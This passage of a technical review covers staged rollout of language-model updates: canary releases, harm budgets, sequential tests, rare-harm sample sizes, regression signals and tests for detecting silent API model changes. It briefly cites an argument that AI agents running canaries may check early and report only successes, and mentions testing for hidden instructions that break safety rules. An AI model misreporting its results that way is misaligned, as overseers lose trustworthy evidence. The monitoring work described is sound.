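| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

If an operator switched models this way and credited each result to the model that finished the task, Opus would seem to lead Haiku by about 4 points, although its real lead is around 20. Luna would seem to beat Sol by more than 13 points, although Sol is far better. Some tasks ended before the switch, so the rows cover slightly different sets of problems, but the difference is too small to explain the reversal.

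The unit of assignment should be at least as large as the stretch of work in which one answer affects the next. This is a conversation for a chatbot without memory, a user for a chatbot that remembers things between conversations, and a whole task for an agent. Google similarly advises that in data-processing systems, the same group of machines should handle a piece of work from start to finish, and the canary should last at least as long as one piece of work. If some of an agent's tasks take two days, only the shorter ones can finish during a one-day canary.

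Larger units make evidence slower to gather. A thousand users who send 20 requests each provide fewer independent observations than 20,000 unrelated requests.

### Setting the ramp with a harm budget

A slow ramp exposes fewer people to a bad candidate but makes everyone else wait longer for a good one. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, turn this trade into a calculation. The operator chooses a measure of how well things go for each user, for example a satisfaction score, and then sets two limits:

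- B, the harm budget, is a negative number. It is the largest total loss the operator will accept across everyone who receives the candidate.
- δ is the tolerated probability of using up that budget.

Let Y(1) be a user's score with the candidate, and Y(0) the score the same user would have had with the baseline. R is the sum of Y(1) − Y(0) over all users who have received the candidate so far. After the last stage, T, the method requires

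P(R_T > B) ≥ 1 − δ

Nobody can observe both scores for one user in the same stage, so the method estimates the missing one from the control group.

It then divides the tolerance among the stages. With T equal stages, each gets a tolerance of Δ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). Before each stage, the method uses the results so far to predict what R will be if m more users receive the candidate. The prediction is a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation that both depend on m. The method picks the largest m for which

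mean(m) − z × sd(m) ≥ B

where z is the number of standard deviations below the mean at which the remaining probability equals Δ. Treating the two sides as equal and rearranging gives a quadratic equation in m, so a computer can find the stage size directly. The method never gives the candidate more than half of the users, because an even split makes the comparison most precise.

As an example, take ten stages of 500 users, a budget of −500 points and a tolerance of 5%. Individual scores have a variance of 10. At the start, the operator knows almost nothing about either variant, and describes each one's average score with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 100. Each stage then has a tolerance of about 0.51%, which makes z about 2.57. In the first stage the predicted mean of R is zero, and the condition becomes

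2.57 × √(200m² + 20m) ≤ 500

The 200m² term comes from uncertainty about the two averages, and the 20m term comes from variation between individual users. The left side is about 474 with 13 users and about 510 with 14, so the first stage has 13 users.

The next stages depend on the results. The table shows how many users get the candidate if the measured averages equal the true ones.

| Stage | Candidate better by 1 point per user | Candidate worse by 1 point per user |
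|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 250 | 139 |
| 3 | 250 | 139 |
| 4 | 250 | 35 |
| 5 | 250 | 9 |

The good candidate reaches half the traffic in the second stage. The bad candidate gets at most three users in each stage after the fifth. Over all ten stages, it reaches about 340 of the 5,000 users and loses about 340 points, well within the budget.

However, the bad candidate still receives 139 users in the third stage, when the data already suggest that it is worse. Because the method moves as fast as the budget allows, it will keep assigning users to a bad candidate until the budget runs out. An operator would want a separate rule for stopping once the evidence is clear. Earlier testing can also speed up the ramp. If it had already reduced the variance of each average from 100 to 1, the first stage could include 132 users.

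In most of the simulations by Li and colleagues, the release used up its budget about 1.2% of the time, well below the tolerated 5%. This held for four patterns of user scores. The method failed when the candidate's effect steadily worsened from stage to stage, because it uses past results to set the size of each stage. That is a serious limitation for chatbots, where harm such as emotional reliance may grow with use.

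The method also adds up all users' harm on a single scale, so 500 users who each lose one point count the same as one user who loses 500. Like Google's error-rate calculation, it therefore does not suit rare, severe harms such as encouraging self-harm. An operator probably needs a rule that stops the release after a single confirmed case of such harm.

A company can also use the method to work out how much risk it has been taking in releases run without it. Li and colleagues applied it to statistics from a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where data scientists had chosen the ramp schedule without an explicit budget. The method would have produced roughly the same schedule with a budget of −1,500, a 1% tolerance and part of the budget held back at first.

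### Soak time and automatic rollback

Soak time is how long an operator holds a release at one stage before sending it more traffic. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives a typical first hold of a few hours to a day, long enough to detect a fivefold increase in crashes but not a subtle change in quality. The right length depends on how long a fault takes to appear. Some performance problems occur only at the busiest time of day, so a canary that runs only overnight will miss them.

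Other faults depend on the state of a user's session. InfoQ (2026) reports that one of the Claude Code faults in spring 2026 was a caching bug that appeared only in stale sessions. A short canary made up of new sessions could have run without triggering it. Anthropic has since said it will add soak periods.

CloudKitchens' system rolls back soon after a check starts to fail but waits longer before it widens a release. This makes sense when a needless rollback only causes some delay. At first, any failed check triggered a rollback, and unreliable measurements caused so many false alarms that engineers became frustrated. The company now divides checks into three levels. The system rolls back immediately when a "critical" check fails, pages an engineer when a "warn" check fails, and only records the failure of a "debug" check. Checks that prove reliable move up a level.

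A language-model developer could use the same arrangement, making crashes a critical check and starting a new automated tone grader at the debug level. If the system analyzes the results repeatedly during the soak, it needs a sequential test, which accounts for repeated analyses.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rolling back a release cannot recall emails that an agent has already sent or undo advice that people have followed. The operator can identify and warn the affected users only if it has logged which variant each person received.

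An operator who rolls back while an agent is in the middle of a task also has to decide whether to keep the unfinished work. If the baseline continues it, it inherits the candidate's edited files and possibly its mistaken reasoning. The switches from a weaker to a stronger model in the study by Ganz and colleagues are a reasonable stand-in for such a rollback. When Opus continued Haiku's work, it solved 69.2% of the problems at an average cost of $1.61. Discarding that work and starting again with Opus would solve 79.2% for $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's work. With the GPT-5.6 models, restarting also solved more problems (83.7% compared with 67.5%), but it cost $0.51 instead of $0.36.

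Keeping the edited files but deleting the history gave results in between, at 72.4% for Opus and 79.7% for Sol. So a developer who can restore the original files should probably restart interrupted tasks. A clean restart isn't possible if the agent has already changed something outside its own workspace.

The candidate's output can also remain in stored data after traffic returns to the baseline. In later conversations, the baseline may read notes that the candidate wrote to a chatbot's memory. If the developer has already trained a new model on the candidate's conversations or ratings, returning traffic to the baseline does not remove their influence from that model. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn, mainly to monitor the effects of switching. The same record would let a developer exclude a withdrawn candidate's replies from future training data.

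Finally, Sadeghian and colleagues warn that an automatic rollback can silently restore a baseline model whose known problems prompted the update. If the candidate fixed a security hole but became less helpful, rolling back reopens the hole.

### Retraining, alerting and rolling back as separate responses

Sadeghian and colleagues propose a system that chooses between these responses when a deployed model gets worse because the world has changed since its training. The system retrains the model only if a detector has found a change, enough recent examples are labelled with correct answers, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but one of these conditions isn't met, it alerts a person and keeps the current model.

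A retrained model first handles 20% of traffic and then all of it, with the old model on standby. The system rolls back if the new model does clearly worse than the old one or worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupted. After a rollback for corrupted data, the system blocks retraining until the data are clean or a long waiting period ends. After a rollback for poor quality, the waiting period is shorter, and the system can retrain early if accuracy collapses.

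This system did better than simpler policies only in some cases, although the researchers had expected it to do better everywhere. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, the best policy on all 13 data streams was either to retrain on a fixed schedule or to retrain whenever the detector found a change. On four streams, there was a clear range of higher weights for retraining in which the full system beat both of these policies and never retraining. On a stream of forest data, for example, the range ran from about 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions per retraining. On the other nine streams, either no such range existed or repeated runs gave conflicting results about it.

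The evidence for the system's separate parts is also mixed. On the streams where the researchers knew when the change began, the system retrained before the change only an eighth to a third as often as the policy that retrained on every detection. But in the test designed to show the value of rollback, which used subtly corrupted data, the system made about 26,000 fewer correct predictions than that policy, out of 539,000.

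The planned test of the two kinds of waiting period found no benefit. The researchers then built a new data stream in which the difference between them would matter, where the system reached 67% accuracy, compared with 62% for a version with a single fixed wait. This shows that having two kinds of waiting period can help, but not how often it would.

Retraining a large language model is far more expensive than one wrong answer, so the results for higher retraining costs are probably more relevant. But those results also come from simulations that weighted every error equally. A policy that looks wasteful in them could be worthwhile if it prevents one very harmful answer.

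## Deciding from live data whether the candidate is worse

During a canary release or an A/B test, the operator wants to check the results often, because a bad candidate harms more people the longer it stays in service. But ordinary statistical tests assume that the operator fixes the sample size in advance and reads the result only once.

### Why repeated checking raises false alarms

A test at the 5% level, read once, raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the two versions are identical. Reading it repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result, which statisticians call peeking, raises that rate. If engineers do this every hour, with equal traffic in each hour, they will reject a harmless candidate about 26% of the time within a day and about 40% of the time within a week.

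Netflix's developers were already rerunning ordinary statistical tests during canaries to try to catch faults early. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) simulated an extreme case of this, running a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs, with the data for both versions drawn from the same distribution. In 100 runs, two standard tests set to a 5% false-alarm rate raised 64 and 57 false alarms. A sequential test, which is designed for repeated checks, raised none.

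### A test that allows repeated checking

A sequential test keeps a running evidence value, E_t, which starts at 1 and tends to grow if the two versions differ. Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* (2022), give a version for counts, such as the number of errors. If the baseline and the candidate handle equal traffic and nothing has changed, the next error is equally likely to come from either. The test uses the errors so far to estimate the probability that the next one will come from a given version:

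q = (1 + errors so far from that version) / (2 + errors so far from both)

When the next error arrives, the test takes q for the version that produced it and updates the evidence:

E_t = E_{t−1} × q / ½

If the versions really are the same, the factor q / ½ averages exactly 1, whatever the value of q. E_t then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who always stopped at $20 would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. In general, when nothing has changed,

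P(sup E_t ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

where sup E_t is the highest value the evidence ever reaches and α is the false alarm rate that the operator will tolerate. So the operator can look after every single error and stop the release as soon as E_t reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% rate.

The table follows one invented canary.

| Errors from the candidate | Errors from the baseline | E_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
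| 2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 6 | 10.8 |
| 22 | 6 | 24.6 |

The operator stops at 22 errors against 6. With 14 errors from each version, E_t would have been only 0.23. An engineer who had planned to look just once, after 20 errors, could have called the split of 15 to 5 significant (p = 0.04). The operator's alarm comes later because the test allows looking at any time.

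If the candidate receives only 5% of traffic, the operator replaces ½ with 0.05 for the candidate's errors and 0.95 for the baseline's. The test remains valid on a busy evening, because extra traffic raises the number of errors from both versions without changing the probability that the next one comes from the candidate. The test assumes that errors are independent, so a single user who triggers ten errors in a row makes the result unreliable.

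Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares how often different tests detect a real, fairly small effect in simulations with 500 users in each group and 14 checks. Tests that allow unlimited checking detected it about 72% of the time. A group sequential test, which divides its 5% false alarm rate among the checks, detected it about 90% of the time. But the group sequential test needs a good estimate of the final sample size, and its false alarm rate rose to 7% or 8% when the experiment ran well past the planned size. It suits an A/B test that analysts check once a day, while a canary that should stop itself within minutes needs a test that allows unlimited checking.

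### Netflix's canary tests

Netflix monitors the delay between a user pressing play and the video starting. A change can lengthen the longest delays, which people with slow connections already experience, without changing the average. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. For each version, their test draws a band around the measured share of delays below every possible length, and the bands are wide enough to remain valid however often someone checks. If the two bands separate anywhere in the harmful direction, the test stops the canary. With 10,000 observations, a 95% band extends about 2.8 percentage points either way, compared with 1.4 for a band that is valid for only one check.

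In one canary, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds, with the false alarm rate set at 1%. By 100 seconds, the engineers could tell that the median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. A failed start may leave no record, so the test measured the time between successful starts, and it detected the drop in successful starts after 11.08 seconds. Netflix's older method would have taken at least 30 minutes in both cases. Lindon and Malek report that their count test took less than a second to catch a fault that would have affected about 60% of devices.

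These times depend on Netflix's traffic and on faults that affect a large share of it. Speed depends on the number of informative events, and a chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 replies produces few of them.

In a 2026 article in *ERCIM News*, Lindon argues that AI makes such tests more necessary. Developers who use coding assistants release changes faster and supervise them less closely, so they rely more on the canary. When a canary fails, an AI agent can also read the changed code, guess the cause, edit the code and launch another canary. Such an agent will repeat the human mistakes of checking early, following up borderline results and reporting only the successes. A false result can then do more damage than a wrong entry in a report, because the agent uses it to choose its next experiments. Lindon gives no measurements of how often this happens, but the statistical argument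 is the same whether a person or a program checks early.

### How many messages a rare harm requires

Suppose a candidate has answered n messages without a single case of some harm. If the true rate is p and the messages are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing is the one where

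e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 30,000 messages without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but not that it is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication.

The same calculation gives the number of messages needed to see a fault at least once. OpenAI says its replay method can detect faults as rare as about 1 in 200,000 messages. The candidate must answer about 600,000 messages to have a 95% chance of showing a fault that rare.

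A clean record is weaker evidence when the trials are not independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that some developers' published results count repeated attempts at one task, while others count a task as a success if any of up to 30 attempts succeeds. The rule of three does not apply directly to either kind of result, and a reported 0% with no sample size supports no bound.

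The meaning of an agent's clean record also depends on whether a failed attempt erases its progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has failed all ten tests of each step in a dangerous four-step task. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress, it could make 10. Both figures assume that the agent is no better at any step in deployment than it was in the tests.

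A fault in the candidate is also not enough to show that it is worse, because the baseline may have the same fault. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, faced a similar problem. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the study could put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But some patients were expected to have liver problems even without the painkiller, so the study added a control group.

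The sample needed for a comparison depends on the size of the difference and on the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting that difference. For a single reading with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

messages, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. To detect a rise from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000, this gives about 235,000 messages per version. By then the baseline will have produced about 24 cases and the candidate about 47. A rise from 10 to 11 per 100,000 would take about 16.5 million messages per version.

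For its WildChat comparison, OpenAI estimated real misbehavior rates from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. A sample of that size would detect the doubling about 73% of the time.

The largest services may have enough traffic to gather the sample quickly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and a canary that received 0.01% of them would handle 250,000 a day. A service with 10 million messages a day would need to send the candidate 1% of its traffic for more than two days. In either case, the candidate would cause about 23 extra harmful replies before the sample was complete. That may be tolerable if the replies are mildly offensive jokes, but not if they encourage suicide, so for the most severe harms it is better to gather the sample in a shadow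 test.

### What users and graders add to these figures

The 235,000 messages have to be independent, and messages from one user are not. Someone who asks for help with self-harm may ask many times. If each user sends m messages and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of one user's messages, the required sample grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 messages per user and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The comparison then needs about 459,000 messages per version, and the search for a 1-in-200,000 fault needs about 1.2 million.

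Grading errors increase the number of messages needed. For example, a grader that catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones per 100,000 will flag 18 replies per 100,000 for the baseline and 26 for the candidate, when the true figures are 10 and 20. Because the difference shrinks from 10 to 8 and false flags raise both counts, the comparison needs about 540,000 independent messages per version, or more than a million with the clustering described above.

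The same grader also makes a single rare fault harder to find. A 95% chance of flagging a 1-in-200,000 fault would require 750,000 independent messages instead of 600,000. Someone would then have to find about three real cases among some 75 false ones. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before giving weight to their report that they found none. For a chatbot, this means checking the grader against human judgments separately for each version, since the grader may make more mistakes on a candidate with a new style.

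### Many metrics and many false alarms

A developer who monitors one kind of harm will miss the others, but each added metric increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent metrics, each tested at the 5% significance level, a harmless candidate has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Lindon writes that a software company may monitor hundreds of metrics in a single canary.

The simplest correction divides the 5% evenly among the metrics. With 20 metrics, each is tested at the 0.25% level, and the earlier comparison needs about 448,000 messages per version instead of 235,000. This reduces needless rollbacks of good candidates, but it also exposes users to bad candidates for longer.

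Lindon recommends a less strict method, e-BH, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false instead of the chance of any false alarm. With m metrics and a limit of α, it ranks the metrics by their evidence values and raises alarms for the top k, where k is the largest number for which all k metrics have values of at least m/(kα). With 200 metrics and a 5% limit, a single metric needs a value of 4,000 to raise an alarm, but ten metrics need only 400 each. The method works even when the metrics are related, as they usually are when one bug both slows a service and increases its errors.

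This helps most when the candidate is worse in many ways. If it is worse in just one, such as giving more help with violent crime, the evidence still has to reach the highest threshold. A developer could therefore leave a short list of severe harms out of the correction and accept more false alarms on them.

### Asking whether the candidate is acceptably close

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of safety if the test had little chance of finding one. With 10,000 messages per version, a doubling from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 messages would produce about one case from the baseline and two from the candidate. The test would almost never detect this difference, and the operator could wrongly conclude that the candidate is no worse.

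A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the candidate is not unacceptably worse. Before the trial, the developer sets a margin, the largest increase in harm that it would accept. The candidate passes only if the upper confidence limit on the increase is below the margin. A small sample gives a wide confidence interval, so the candidate fails for lack of evidence, whereas an ordinary test would have passed it.

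Suppose the true rate for both versions is 10 cases per 100,000 messages, and the developer wants to rule out an increase of 10 per 100,000. With 80% power and a one-sided 2.5% test, this takes about 157,000 messages per version. Ruling out an increase of 2 per 100,000 takes 25 times as many, or about 3.9 million.

Lindon and colleagues built a similar rule into their sequential test. The developer picks a tolerance, and the canary ends successfully once the confidence limits show that the two distributions differ by less than this tolerance everywhere. The rule also limits the sample size, but with a tolerance of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the maximum is about 1.3 million observations per version. That tolerance also allows a difference of up to 1,000 cases per 100,000, so the method suits delays and ratings much better than rare harms, which need a test of counts.

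Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be. On a service with 10 million messages a day, a margin of 10 per 100,000 allows up to 1,000 more harmful replies every day. Permitted increases can also compound, so ten successive releases that each pass but raise a harm by 10% will together multiply it by about 2.6. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, as well as with the current baseline, would reveal the cumulative increase.

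Poor graders are also more dangerous in a non-inferiority test than in an ordinary one. A grader that misses half of all harmful replies halves the measured increase in harmful replies. This makes a real difference harder to find in an ordinary test, but in a non-inferiority test it helps a bad candidate pass. The developer should reduce the margin to match what the grader can detect.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

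*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to estimate rare harms before they happen. A prompt that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. The method estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a small test set and takes the ten prompts with the highest values. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest probabilities tend to rise in a straight line as the number of prompts grows. Extending the line predicts how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to get a harmful answer.

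In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk across 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Of the forecasts for the worst prompt among these requests, 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts this coarse can't separate two similar versions, but a developer could use them to predict that a canary release with no failures so far will have some later. The experiments forecast risk for prompt sets at most 1,000 times larger than the original, and the larger set always contained the same kinds of prompt.

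Other methods reduce the number of answers needed for each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often counts as a thousandth of a case. This method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

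If the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the real model does produce, a few answers can receive very large weights and make the estimate unstable, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains. Liu and colleagues avoid altering the model. Their method pauses partway through writing many answers, copies the unfinished ones that seem to be heading toward harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average.

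*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares several estimators on small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some often returned zero, while another tended to overestimate. The best estimator depended on how much worse it is to miss a fault than to raise a false alarm. For a release decision where the possible harm is severe, an estimator that tends to overestimate is probably the better choice.

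All of these estimates depend on the prompts. Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about 5 in a trillion. When they asked for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender", the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. A developer therefore needs many prompts in users' own words, and the canary is one source of them. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast throughout a deployment, to estimate how much longer it can continue at low risk. A developer could use such a forecast to halt a ramp before the first harmful reply, provided that later users make much the same requests as earlier ones.

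## Finding out how two versions behave differently

Canary checks and sequential tests apply only to quantities that somebody has chosen to count, such as crashes or hateful replies, but a candidate can also change in other ways. To find such a change, a developer has to detect that behavior has changed and then work out how. A program can do most of the detecting. Describing the change is harder, and the methods for it are newer.

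### Counting changed outcomes

The simplest measure is the share of requests on which the two versions reach different outcomes. For consecutive versions t and t + 1, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, write it as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where x is a request and g is the outcome, for example whether the system answers, declines, passes the request to a person or authorizes an action. The developer estimates D by running both versions on the same test set.

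The outcome can also be simply right or wrong. Suppose that on 1,000 questions accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, while 5% of the questions go from right to wrong:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Baseline wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The outcome changed on 140 questions, so D is 14%, although accuracy rose by only 4 points. Researchers call the 50 answers that went from right to wrong negative flips. They make up one in 16 of the answers the old version got right. If most of them concern drug doses, the update has made a product for nurses worse.

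Abbas and colleagues point out that a high D may reflect improvements rather than failures. The developer can use it to identify which requests to inspect. D does not capture changes in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same, so it remains at zero when a model still answers but starts giving worse advice.

The developer also has to account for the baseline giving different results when it is run again. If a model gets a question right nine times out of ten, two runs will produce different outcomes 18% of the time. Running the baseline twice on the test set shows how much disagreement (D) to expect when nothing has changed.

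Overall scores can hide regressions in simpler systems too. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) compared four versions of a text classifier, a program that assigns labels to text. They altered labelled examples in ten ways, each with a predictable effect on the correct label. For instance, a spelling mistake should not usually turn a favorable review into an unfavorable one. Over three updates they found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release, although common updates could leave overall performance intact.

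### Predicting which items will regress

Live traffic, unlike a test set, doesn't come with correct answers. If an operator could predict which requests the candidate would get wrong and the baseline would get right, it could send those requests to the baseline. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looked for a signal that predicts such requests, using six updates of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

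One signal was the candidate's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Another was likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable the candidate's answer is under the candidate than under the baseline. The researchers scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen regression above a randomly chosen item that did not regress, so guessing scores 0.5.

No signal was best in every case. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while measures of drift more often added information on harder mathematics and code. Combining several drift signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

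Confidence also depended on knowing which questions the baseline had answered correctly, and an operator would not have that information. On a large multiple-choice test, it scored 0.82 to 0.85 on those questions but only 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. Without that information, likelihood drift did better on some updates. On one programming test, it scored 0.72 for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but only 0.51 for an update of Google's Gemma.

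Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This fixed some regressions but lost some of the new model's improvements. Of the three cases they discuss in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems on a test of 164. They also chose the signal after seeing the results. The method is therefore not yet a practical safeguard, and a developer still needs labelled examples of the tasks that matter most.

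### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

D requires outcomes that a program can classify, but a two-sample test works on the answers themselves. It measures the difference between a set of answers from each version and calculates how often a difference that large would arise if the same model had written both sets.

A test of whether two deployments differ is useful when they should be identical, such as when a company serves its baseline on several kinds of chip or has just completed a rollback. It could have helped reveal Anthropic's 2025 routing error. A developer that has just retrained a model does not need the test to know that the model has changed, but the test also helps outsiders, who cannot see what a provider has changed.

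One such test uses energy distance. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send a service 800 requests for answers of a few tokens each, using a fixed set of prompts. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each prompt they calculate

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

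Suppose the old version replies "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, the new version always replies "yes", and the two words are one unit apart. The average distance is 0.5 between replies from different versions, 0.5 between two replies from the old version, and 0 between two replies from the new version. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If both versions split their replies evenly, the energy distance is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

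The researchers add up the distances between the old and new answers for all the prompts. To judge whether the total is large, they repeatedly shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random and recalculate the total. If few random splits give a total as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. A sequential test combines the evidence from successive checks.

In trials with hourly checks, the system detected a change of model family, a version upgrade, new serving software and less precise weights at the first check afterwards. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The team also monitored several companies that served the same open model, Kimi K2. Nearly every check of one company's service in November 2025 detected a change, while the service run by the model's creator, Moonshot, stayed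 stable. A third company confirmed that an alarm in December coincided with a move to different hardware.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need far fewer requests because they choose the most sensitive prompts. They look for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable first token of the answer. If z₁ and z₂ are the scores that the model gives these two tokens, and τ is the temperature, the first token's share of the probability is

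p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/τ))

At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each have a 50% probability. If an update raises the first token's logit, z₁, by 0.05, that token's probability rises to 99.3%. For an ordinary prompt where z₁ already leads by 2, the same update has no measurable effect. A tester can easily find border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. On most commercial services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

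Each later check samples each of five border inputs three times. On a benchmark of small deliberate changes to nine open models, this method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Checking every hour for a year would cost about $2.20 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best competing method that also used only the text scored 61% at that cost and 88% at $67. The new method still scored 87% when the change was a single step of fine-tuning on one example.

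The researchers then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one of these, the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one, which its public changelog confirms.

A third approach compares the service with a genuine copy of the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the auditor collects one answer from the service and 100 from the genuine model for each of 100 prompts. The auditor scores each answer by how predictable its words are to the genuine model, then finds where the service's answer ranks among the genuine model's answers to the same prompt. If the models are identical, these ranks should spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A cluster near one end suggests a different model.

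Zhu and colleagues also considered a dishonest provider that uses a cheaper model for only some requests. They averaged the test's detection rate over every share of substituted requests, from none to all. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden instructions meant to break a model's safety rules, and 0.39 to 0.64 for weights stored in four bits each. For eight-bit weights, it was about 0.05 for two of the three models, which is the test's false alarm rate.

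| Test | Access needed | Cost of one check | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy distance | Text of short answers | 800 short requests | Four of five kinds of change found at the next check |
| Border inputs | First token, at the lowest temperature | 15 one-token requests, after a search for suitable prompts | Score of 0.90 on small changes (0.5 is guessing) |
| Rank-based uniformity | Text, plus a genuine copy of the model | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers | Strong on hidden instructions, weak on eight-bit weights |

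The accuracy figures come from different experiments, so they cannot be used to rank the tests. Outsiders cannot use the rank-based test when a provider keeps its model's weights secret.

A highly sensitive test can raise an alarm when a provider changes hardware or software without making its answers any worse. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) therefore compares a service with a range of legitimate ways to run the same model, and raises an alarm only when the answers fall outside that range. The test met its false alarm target on all 26 honest services in the study. It can still detect when another model answers 10% of requests, and the check takes a few hundred requests and costs a few cents.

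Even a real change may not affect answer quality. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found little association between two measures of drift at hosting companies and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. However, extreme drift coincided with falling pass rates on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. A change that doesn't affect accuracy on exam questions may therefore still harm performance on longer tasks.

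### Gates for firms that build on hosted models

When a firm builds its product on another company's model, its baseline can change without notice, because the provider can alter the weights, safety rules or serving software while keeping the service's name and address the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The provider's tests may miss such a problem because they do not include each customer's requirements. For example, a model can improve on average and still break a billing system by adding a sentence of explanation to its output.

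Chishti and colleagues propose that the customer set up its own compatibility gate for model updates. The customer first writes a production contract, a list of measurable requirements. In their example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must follow the required format, and security tests must find no violations. The customer then groups its test prompts by type of risk, runs each prompt several times, and compares the results for each group with the contract. If any group fails, the gate blocks the update until someone has reviewed it, even if the other groups did well.

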